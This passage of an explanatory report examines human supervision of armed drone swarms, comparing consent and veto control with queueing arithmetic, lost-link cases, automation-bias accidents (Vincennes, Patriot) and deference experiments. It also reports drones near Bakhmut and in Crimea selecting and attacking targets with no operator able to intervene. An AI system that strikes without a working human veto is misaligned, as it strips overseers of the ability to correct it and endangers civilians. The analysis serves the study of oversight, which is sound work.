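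When one person supervises many machines, the number may reflect the software's abilities more than the person's. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that their company's software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Once software plans the routes and assigns the tasks, a developer can add aircraft without adding many commands, until the network or the airspace becomes too crowded.

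Robert Tollast researches land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he thinks "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" describes most of today's swarms better than the word "swarm" does. In his stricter sense, a swarm is a group of drones that are collectively intelligent and react to new situations by themselves. Developers have demonstrated swarms to some extent in live-fire trials, he writes, but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

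Tollast recalls a 2007 study that predicted one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and says that 100 is possible today. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015. Tollast also expects useful gains well short of full autonomy. One operator might use an app to plan a long-range attack by dozens of drones, and the drones might change course by themselves if they encountered jamming.

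The prediction of five and the figure of 100 may be compatible, because they could describe different work. A person who has to attend to each vehicle in turn could plausibly supervise five, which is within the range that Crandall and Cummings found. A hundred is plausible if she commands groups and software controls the individual vehicles.

### Moving a group and judging an attack

Adding drones increases the work of judging targets more than the work of giving orders. An operator can send 20 drones to search a village with a single order, and sending 40 would take little more effort. But if each drone then nominates a target, she has 40 targets to judge instead of 20. She must judge each one separately, because one drone may have found a rocket launcher and another a tractor. Under veto control, the drones would strike any target she did not review in time.

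She could still use her mission veto to recall all the drones, but that would spare the rocket launcher as well as the tractor. A commander under pressure who faced that choice every few minutes might stop recalling drones.

Neither the maze experiment nor the Fort Campbell exercise tested whether one person could judge many attacks. The maze came closer, because participants had to complete a recognition task before a robot could pick up each object. But every object was worth collecting, so nobody had a reason to refuse one. At Fort Campbell, the tags identified each target. The reductions of 36% and 67% that Cummings and Mitchell report are also in the number of drones a person can handle, not in how well she decides whether to strike.

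*Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Mobility Engineering Technology, describes a version of an MIT simulator in which a single operator sends out air, surface and underwater vehicles to identify and attack several enemies at once while protecting something of value. The simulator's designers wanted to learn how to keep the operator's workload at a suitable level and prevent information overload.

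A direct test of the veto would have to include targets nominated by mistake. Researchers could give participants a stream of proposed targets, some of them civilian, and increase the number of drones from one session to the next. They would count the wrong strikes each participant stopped and the correct ones each participant blocked. This would show how many drones people could supervise before they began to let wrong strikes through, which could be far fewer than they could move around a map.

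## When does a reviewer run out of time to veto?

A reviewer runs out of time when machines nominate targets faster than she can judge them, or when a single judgement takes longer than the time left before the strike. Adding reviewers can clear a backlog, but it does not make any one judgement faster. Even a veto sent in time is useless if jamming keeps it from reaching the drone.

### Two hundred drones and one reviewer

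Suppose 200 drones each nominate one target every ten minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each nomination. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. Together, the drones nominate 20 targets a minute, which is enough work to fill ten reviewers' time completely:

20 nominations a minute × 0.5 minutes each = 10 reviewers

A single reviewer can judge two nominations a minute, so if 20 arrive in a minute, 18 go unreviewed. Those 18 strikes go ahead under veto control but not under consent control.

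Suppose also that one nomination in 20 is a mistake. Under veto control, about one of the 18 unreviewed strikes each minute would then be a mistake. Consent control would prevent that strike, but it would also prevent about 17 attacks on genuine targets, and a commander who is losing a battle might not accept that. If the reviewer canceled every strike she had not judged, veto control would become consent control, with the same loss.

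The result depends heavily on the *review time*, the time a person needs to judge one nomination. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of drones, participants got an alert that a drone was in a critical situation, watched for ten more seconds, then had up to seven seconds to choose one of several actions or reject them all. If a reviewer could judge a target in those 17 seconds, six reviewers could keep up with the 200 drones. But the participants were choosing how a drone should get out of trouble, which may be much easier than deciding whether a truck is carrying ammunition or vegetables.

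More capable software does not always shorten the review either. In a US Air Force experiment, people planning routes for one or three simulated drones took longer when the software did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions (Ruff and Calhoun 2013, *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*).

### Why ten reviewers are too few

Ten reviewers could keep up with 20 nominations a minute only if the nominations arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 30 seconds. In practice, one minute might bring 14 nominations and the next 26. Reviewers cannot save unused time from a quiet minute for a busy one. Because they have no spare capacity to clear the backlog, it tends to grow until nominations reach their deadlines.

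*Erlang C*, a formula named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, predicts how often someone will have to wait in a case like this. Telephone companies use it to work out how often a caller will find every operator busy. It needs only the rate at which calls arrive, their average length and the number of operators. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that most are short and a few are long, and that every caller waits in one queue until an operator is free. If we treat the nominations as calls and the reviewers as operators, it gives these results:

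| Reviewers | Nominations that have to wait | Nominations that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The backlog keeps growing | The backlog keeps growing |
| 11 | 68% | 25% |
| 12 | 45% | 6% |
| 13 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 14 | 17% | 0.3% |

Twelve reviewers can judge 24 nominations a minute, four more than arrive. The share still waiting shrinks exponentially at a rate set by that spare capacity. After half a minute, it is:

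45% × e^(−4 × 0.5) = 45% × 0.135 ≈ 6%

About 73 nominations an hour wait more than 30 seconds before anyone starts to review them, even though each reviewer is idle for a sixth of the time on average. A force that wants fast reviews has to employ reviewers who are idle some of the time, which is difficult if it bought the drones to get by with fewer people.

These assumptions could make the estimated wait too long or too short. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be roughly half as long. But nominations may come in bursts, which would lengthen the wait. If all 200 drones reached a town together and each nominated a target at once, 12 reviewers would need more than eight minutes to judge them all. An enemy could cause such a burst by putting out decoys.

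### When the window is too short

A reviewer must also finish judging a nomination before the *veto window* closes. This window runs from the nomination to the last moment at which someone can stop the strike. The next table shows how many nominations reviewers would not finish judging in time, under the same assumptions.

| Veto window | Missed with 12 reviewers | Missed with unlimited reviewers |
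|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 71% | 61% |
| 30 seconds | 47% | 37% |
| 1 minute | 19% | 14% |
| 2 minutes | 2.6% | 1.8% |

With unlimited reviewers, no nomination waits, so the last column counts only reviews that take longer than the window. If the window is one minute, unlimited reviewers would reduce the missed share only from 19% to 14%. The figures for 12 reviewers are slightly too high, because in the formula reviewers finish every case, whereas real reviewers could skip cases whose deadline had passed. The figures for short windows also depend on some reviews being very quick, since if every review took exactly 30 seconds, none would finish within a 15-second window.

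Faster machines can therefore defeat a veto without outnumbering the reviewers any further. Suppose there are still about 17 drones per reviewer, and each drone nominates a vehicle from a kilometre away and flies straight towards it at 60 kilometres an hour. The reviewers have a minute. If the drones fly at 120 kilometres an hour, the reviewers have 30 seconds, and the missed share rises from 19% to 47%. Under veto control, about nine strikes a minute would then go ahead without a finished review, instead of about four.

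Faster nomination has a similar effect. If better sensors let each drone find a target every five minutes instead of every ten, the drones nominate 40 targets a minute. Twelve reviewers can judge 24, so at least 16 a minute go unreviewed however long the window is. Doubling the fleet to 400 drones at the original rate, without adding reviewers, would do the same.

If the force doubles both the drones and the reviewers, waits get shorter because a larger group of reviewers copes better with random bursts of nominations. With 400 drones and 24 reviewers, only about 0.5% of nominations wait more than 30 seconds. The number of drones per person is therefore a poor guide to whether a veto works unless we also know how often each drone nominates a target and how long the veto window lasts.

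A supervisor under veto control must also decide when to step in. If she stops a drone's strike early, she acts on weak evidence, perhaps a blurred picture of a truck. The picture improves as the drone gets closer, but if she waits for a clear one, she may have no time left to stop the strike. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied the same dilemma in air traffic control, under proposals that would let aircraft choose more of their own paths and leave the controller to manage exceptions.

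*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that people who work with drone swarms may remain formally responsible for them while losing the practical conditions for interrupting them. The paper is mainly about disaster response, but a reviewer who can judge only two nominations out of 20 is in that position. Longo also discusses *adaptive autonomy*, in which software takes over tasks when it estimates that the operator is overloaded. If a weapon switched from consent control to veto control at such a moment, the reviewer's silence would start to count as permission just when she was least able to respond.

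### Consent and veto control in experiments

A few experiments have compared the two kinds of control directly, using simulated drones. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four drones in a target-finding task, using manual, consent or veto control. The reliability of the software's advice also varied. Consent control gave the best performance and the best awareness of what was happening. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

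Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment with 12 people, mostly students and military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the full results. There were four versions of the software, with three participants using each:

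- *Manual* showed the schedule as a table of text.
- *Passive* showed it as a coloured timeline.
- *Active* added warnings of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them.
- *Super-active* armed and fired the weapons automatically, after giving the participant up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

In the first three versions, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, so no strike happened unless they acted. Only the last, the super-active version, used veto control. Every participant completed a quiet session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13. During each session, messages with an audible alert cancelled some of the targets. Participants using the super-active version had to match each message to the right drone and veto its strike.

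The veto group performed best overall in the busy session, though only its lead over the active group was statistically significant. It also had a better grasp of current events than the other groups, probably because the software did the arming and firing. But it destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive or active groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that the veto group's members had come to rely on the software and did not check its strikes against the latest orders. They concluded that veto control may be unsuitable for actions where a mistake would have severe consequences, such as releasing a weapon.

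The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The participants wrongly destroyed only eight targets in total, and the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. The manual group also destroyed more cancelled targets than the two middle groups, although its members fired every weapon themselves. Consent control may therefore offer little protection if a poor display keeps people from noticing that their orders have changed.

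The number of unexpected events had a clearer effect. Participants made seven of the eight wrong strikes in the busy session. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rate was about 19% in the busy session and about 4% in the quiet one. Every participant had four drones in both sessions, so the ratio of machines to people did not change.

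Mitchell and colleagues also measured why drones waited for attention. Only 5% of the waiting in the quiet session and 11% in the busy one happened while the participant dealt with another drone in the queue. Most of it, 63% and 72%, happened because participants failed to notice that a drone needed them. Erlang C leaves out this delay because it assumes a free reviewer starts on the next nomination immediately. Twelve real reviewers would probably miss more nominations than the formula predicts.

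Overloaded participants coped in two ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. Ignoring some drones worked better in the game but would be dangerous with armed drones under veto control.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports a later experiment in which people identified targets with a simulated drone. In the four modes tested, the software left the work to them, gave advice, acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it. Participants performed better and felt less stress and workload in the consent and veto modes than in the other two. They were slightly more stressed in the veto mode than in the consent mode. One said, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

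These experiments do not show which arrangement lets fewer wrong strikes through. Most measured performance, workload or awareness, and the one that counted wrong strikes was very small. Nobody had to review close to 20 nominations a minute. The experiments do suggest that a force could adopt veto control because operators get more done with it, and discover the wrong strikes only later.

Mixing consent control and veto control could cause further mistakes. In other experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people first assigned tasks to drones and then planned their routes. They did worse on several tasks when the software did much of one job and little of the other than when it helped equally with both. Some acted on a false belief about which setting was in use. None of these tasks involved firing a weapon, but a supervisor with some drones under consent control and others under veto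 control might ignore a nomination because she thought silence would prevent the strike.

### A veto that cannot reach the machine

We have assumed so far that every decision reaches the drone. In *lost link*, a machine can no longer receive its operator's signals, perhaps because of jamming, distance or a hill in the way, so a reviewer cannot veto what it does.

Under consent control, a drone that loses its link before it has approval does not strike. Under veto control, the absence of a veto is ambiguous. The reviewer may be content with the strike, or busy with another drone, or pressing the cancel button while a jammer blocks the signal. Designers can remove some of this ambiguity by having the ground station send a regular signal and programming the drone to treat its absence as lost link. They must then decide what the drone does next:

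- *Hold.* The drone stops attacking and circles until the link comes back. This preserves the veto, but uses up the battery and leaves the drone exposed, so it needs a further instruction for when its power runs low.
- *Return.* The drone flies home or to a place where it had a signal. This also preserves the veto, but an enemy can then turn back a whole attack with a jammer.
- *Continue.* The drone carries on with its mission. Jamming no longer stops the attack, but it does stop anyone from calling the attack off.

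A drone that continues after losing its link might fly on to a vehicle that a person had already approved for attack, or it might keep searching for targets as an autonomous weapon, bound only by limits its commander set in advance.

Even those limits depend on the drone being able to determine its position. Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as radio links, and a drone that has lost its position may be unable to fly home or stay inside the permitted area. But in trials of DARPA's CODE programme, drones kept cooperating without communications or GPS, as Grosvenor and colleagues note.

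The Chinese broadcast of one soldier with 200 drones included a similar claim. According to the drone news website DroneXL, Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the Chinese military university that ran the test, said that jammed drones could still plan their own routes and search an area. The drones could also reportedly negotiate with one another to switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles. Xiang's claim about jammed drones covered only flying and searching, but if a drone with those abilities also had permission to strike while jammed, the soldier could not veto the strike.

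A link can also fail in part. The drone may still receive commands while its video no longer reaches the reviewer, so she can stop a strike but cannot tell whether she should. Signals may instead arrive late. At Fort Campbell, some position reports took at least half a minute to reach the commander. With a 30-second veto window, a nomination delayed that long would appear on her screen after the strike.

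Some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. The drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as light that radio jammers cannot affect. DroneXL reports that Russian jamming initially stopped 90% of Ukrainian drones, and that fibre-optic drones were one response. Even in an area full of jammers, the pilot can watch the target and veto the strike until the last moment by turning the drone away.

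The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. DroneXL gives its length as 10 to 20 kilometres, which is enough for much of the fighting near a front line but far too short for a long-range attack drone. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The fibre can catch on trees and buildings or snap in a sharp turn, and drones in a large group could tangle their cables if their paths cross. If the fibre breaks, the drone needs a fallback instruction, like any other drone that loses its link.

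Cable also doesn't reduce the reviewer's workload. If all 200 drones in the example had unbreakable fibres, they would still nominate 20 targets a minute, and one reviewer would still have time to check only two of them.

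## Do people use a veto when they have one?

People often overrule machines, but they are bad at telling when the machine is wrong. In the most cited accidents, at sea in 1988 and in the Iraq war in 2003, crews fired when they could have held back. The software misidentified the aircraft only in 2003.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a vegetable truck that the software labelled military. In an *error of omission*, the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. She might overlook a school bus beside the target because the software marked only the target.

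*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects sound advice because it comes from software. Counting refusals therefore does not show whether a veto works. A reviewer who refused one nomination in ten at random would appear to be using her veto but would stop only a tenth of the wrong strikes.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing some 290 people. Singer presented the accident as a case of a crew deferring to Aegis, the ship's combat computer. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a different account, because investigators recovered the ship's data tapes and found them accurate. This is what the tapes and the witnesses showed, in Greenwich time:

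| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, climbing from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | The aircraft at about 6,000 feet, sending a transponder code of a type that airliners use | Announced an F-14 fighter, after one operator saw a military code |
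| 06:51 | A steady climb through 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | More than 11,000 feet at 15 miles | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54 | More than 12,000 feet and still climbing | Fired two missiles |

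One of the crew's two mistakes about the airliner was identifying it as an F-14. The operator who announced the F-14 had seen a military code on a separate device, which he had to re-aim by hand as the aircraft moved. He had probably left it pointing at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main system never recorded that code for the airliner.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because they came from a petty officer whose own console should have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to see what he expected an attacking fighter to do. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* points to a fault in the system's design. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate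 data for the Navy jet, which was descending at 450 knots.

Anyone looking at the right console could have seen whether the aircraft was descending, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show changes in altitude, and the senior air-defence officer did not check the read-out at his own position. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought this officer's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude alone would have changed the decision.

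The captain made his decision seven minutes after the first detection, but he learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before he fired, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Meanwhile, his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The aircraft was heading towards the ship and did not answer the radio.

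The captain had consent control over the missiles, which could not launch until he turned a key. But under standing instructions, every aircraft coming from Iran was labelled an assumed enemy until someone showed otherwise. The captain also practised "command by negation", under which his officers' work stood unless he objected. He therefore had something closer to veto control over the information he used to decide whether to consent.

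The crew was trying to hurry the shot. One operator pressed the button that requested radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, but the computer delayed the shot because an officer had not completed the authorisation.

In the accident, Aegis gave the crew correct measurements, and they drew the wrong conclusion from them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) instead treats the accident as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement.

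The clearest case of undue trust in a machine that day was on another ship, USS Sides. Its captain was tracking the same aircraft and had decided that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their software had misidentified, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to a British defence ministry summary quoted by The Register (2004), the Patriot unit mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so to the crew the aircraft looked like a weapon aimed at their own radar. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the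 system had classified as a ballistic missile.

Patriot's computers analyse radar signals and show their conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge, which friendly transponders should answer. Aviation Week reported that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in perceived self-defence. The crew decided to fire, so they could have held back. They reportedly had only seconds to decide, though no public timeline is as detailed as the one for the Vincennes.

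The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that instructors had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when people cannot judge each target in time, but in this war Iraq fired few missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, and many allied aircraft were flying. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that said Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

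These crews probably trusted the software too much, but they also had little to check it against. The board found that the coded challenge performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links to other radars were weak or missing, so a battery could be "very much alone". Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had correct data in front of them and did not look at it, the Patriot crews may have looked and found only the wrong icon.

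The board recommended that the military give operators more control over the system's major actions, repair the coded challenge, and share more data between air-defence systems. With more control alone, the crews would still not have known that the icon was wrong.

### What people do when software contradicts them

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how often people defer to machines by testing about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States.

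Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants learned either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, or that its testing and training were still under way. The advice was right in four of the eight conditions with advice and wrong in the other four. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice.

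Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it contradicted a participant in only about half of those rounds, regardless of her skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of switching after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25% for people in the middle range and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

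The top of that curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching an answer is also not necessarily an error, since someone who switches less often may be ignoring good advice. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that went in the right direction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI score increased.

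How often participants switched to the algorithm's answer also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. The average participant got just over half the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval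 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets were also better at matching their caution to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it was well tested as when it was not, while the civilians switched about as often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of these trials, but this figure is probably too high. Only about half the trials contained sound advice, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the sound advice. The count seems to include participants who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

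Both experiments may make people look more independent than a weapon's supervisor would be. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while a supervisor usually sees the machine's nomination first and may never form a view of her own. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The "algorithm" was a short message whose content the researchers assigned at random, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a language model that can argue for its recommendation.

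### When is it rational to defer?

If software is right 95% of the time and a tired reviewer is right less often, one can argue that she should not override it. The arithmetic partly supports this.

Suppose the software nominates 2,000 targets, 1,900 correctly and 100 by mistake. A reviewer who approves them all lets through 100 wrong strikes. Another reviewer judges each target for herself and is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the target is genuine. She stops 90 of the wrong strikes, but she lets through the other 10 and blocks 190 correct ones. That is 200 errors, twice as many as the reviewer who approves everything.

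Whether she helps depends on how bad each error is. She prevents 90 wrong strikes at the price of 190 lost targets, so her veto is worth having if a wrong strike is more than 190/90, or about 2.1, times as bad as a lost target. For a reviewer with error rate *e*, the threshold is:

(0.95 × *e*) / (0.05 × (1 − *e*)) = 19 × *e* / (1 − *e*)

| Reviewer's error rate | Wrong strikes stopped, out of 100 | Correct strikes blocked, out of 1,900 | The veto helps if a wrong strike is worse than a lost target by a factor of more than |
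|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 38 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90 | 190 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 80 | 380 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 70 | 570 | 8.1 |

If a wrong strike would kill a family in a truck and blocking a correct one would spare a truckload of ammunition, many people would accept even the last row. For a ship under missile attack, blocking a correct shot is the worse mistake because it could kill the whole crew. Deferring to the system is then reasonable unless the reviewer is very accurate or the target might be an airliner.

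The table assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the same blurred picture misleads both, she will stop fewer wrong strikes. If she stops only 50 of the 100 wrong strikes while still blocking 190 correct ones, the threshold rises from 2.1 to 3.8.

It also depends on her acting on every doubt. A reviewer who objects only when the evidence is strong can improve on the software, even if blocking a correct strike counts as much as allowing a wrong one. If she stops 50 wrong strikes and blocks ten correct ones, total errors fall from 100 to 60. So when a machine is 95% accurate, she needs good evidence to overrule it, but its decisions are still worth checking.

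The reviewer with a 10% error rate prevents 90 wrong strikes, but about two-thirds of the 280 nominations she refuses are genuine targets. A commander who checked her record might conclude that she was a bad reviewer and press her to refuse less often.

The argument for deference also depends on what "95% accurate" measures. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 2003, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two of those aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets in these figures. Because friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong targets. These figures count shots rather than recommendations, so they do not show how many wrong recommendations the crews refused. A crew deciding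 whether to fire needs to know how often the system's nominations are wrong, which can be much more often than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Training, explanations, time and accountability

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they do not prove it. The academy teaches cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they were better at the task from the start. They got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did. In the combined sample, people who knew more about AI were not clearly less likely to follow wrong advice, so general lessons about AI may not be what protected the cadets.

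Training can also make the bias worse, as it probably did for the Patriot crews, and daily experience may do the same. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a thousand correct nominations has had little practice at spotting a wrong one, and she would get even less if the software improved.

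*Explanations* have a mixed record. In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues also draw on, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people check the software's output for themselves, and warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. If a drone displayed "military truck, 94%", its supervisor would know how confident the software was but would have no help in checking whether the object was a military truck. After the Vincennes accident, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted a more modest aid, a sign on the large screen showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would have given the captain a fact he could use to challenge his own officers.

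More *time* should help, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer. Difficulty depended on both the seconds allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could be the cause. The captain of the Vincennes held fire at 20 miles, but during the extra minute he received a false report that the aircraft was descending. Checking the altitude would have taken a few seconds. Time helps only if someone uses it to look at independent evidence, and a reviewer who approves targets within seconds, as some disputed reports from Gaza describe, can hardly do so.

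Neither survey experiment varied accountability, and the accidents suggest that its effect depends on what people are held accountable for. After an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. A captain who held fire and lost his ship would have had to explain why. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, and Central Command found that those who shot down the Tornado had followed procedure.

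Veto control could weaken accountability further. In psychological studies that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If a supervisor stops a justified strike, her commander can trace that decision to her. If she lets a mistaken strike through, she has only failed to intervene, and she can point out that the software was usually right.

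## How much have humans decided in recent wars?

In most documented strikes, a person chose the target. The exceptions involve a few drones in Ukraine that reportedly picked at least part of their target themselves, when nobody could stop them. In Gaza and Iran, people approved the targets, but insiders describe checks that were too hurried or shallow to catch serious mistakes.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

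Most AI targeting in Ukraine has been *terminal guidance*, in which software steers a drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target a person chose. A pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that neither side had used machine vision on a large scale for anything else by August 2026.

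Pilots need this help because they often lose the signal just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or gets close to a jammer. Amy McAuliffe recounts in Salon that a Ukrainian FPV drone lost contact with its operator in November 2025 and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had selected the tank before the link failed.

McAuliffe also describes a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over its final 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. If the link still works, the pilot may be able to take back control and turn the drone away. If the link has failed, he cannot call off the attack, even if a child runs up to the target vehicle. Some older weapons allow even less control, since an artillery crew can never recall a shell, which may be in the air for longer.

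The gap between decision and impact can be much longer for Russia's Shahed-type drones, known as Gerans, including those with a seeker. A Geran flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes three hours to reach a target 540 kilometres away. Unless the drone has a working link, nobody can respond to changes at the target during the flight.

Drones with any autonomous function are reportedly a small share of the total, though no reliable count exists. Drones that choose their own targets are probably even rarer, because both countries appear to be testing them rather than using them routinely.

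### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction about two years earlier. If he is right, they may have been the first autonomous drones known to have killed anyone. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked by itself in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

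The Ukrainian news site Glavcom relays Kokhanovskyy's account of the test from a report in New Scientist. Crews assigned the ten quadcopters a stretch of the front near Bakhmut. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then began to attack whatever their software recognised, in what the company called "Terminator" mode. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

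On this account, software chose every target within an area that people had chosen. Commanders could veto a mission before launch, but once the drones were searching, nobody could stop them from attacking a soldier who was trying to surrender.

The evidence is thin. Nobody has a recording of the attack. The crews inspected the area afterwards with piloted drones and concluded that the test had killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck. Such an inspection can show that people died, but not how the drones selected them, and on a busy stretch of front it may not even show which weapon killed them. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which would leave it unclear whether they selected the targets themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the test as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story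 because he sells drones.

His company has not repeated the trial. He says a defence ministry rule has prevented wider use by requiring a person to take part in the final stage of an attack, and that officials are discussing with drone makers whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control, though he can't speak for other units.

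Ukraine has also tested such weapons more recently. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine had struck targets in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He added that Ukraine had not mass-produced it. In August Meduza knew of no reported deaths. These strikes seem to break the ministry's rule, unless the rule exempts tests.

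Anthony King of the University of Exeter argues that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. If he is right, Ukrainian commanders have a practical reason to keep a human operator in control wherever the communications link holds.

### Russian drones without antennas

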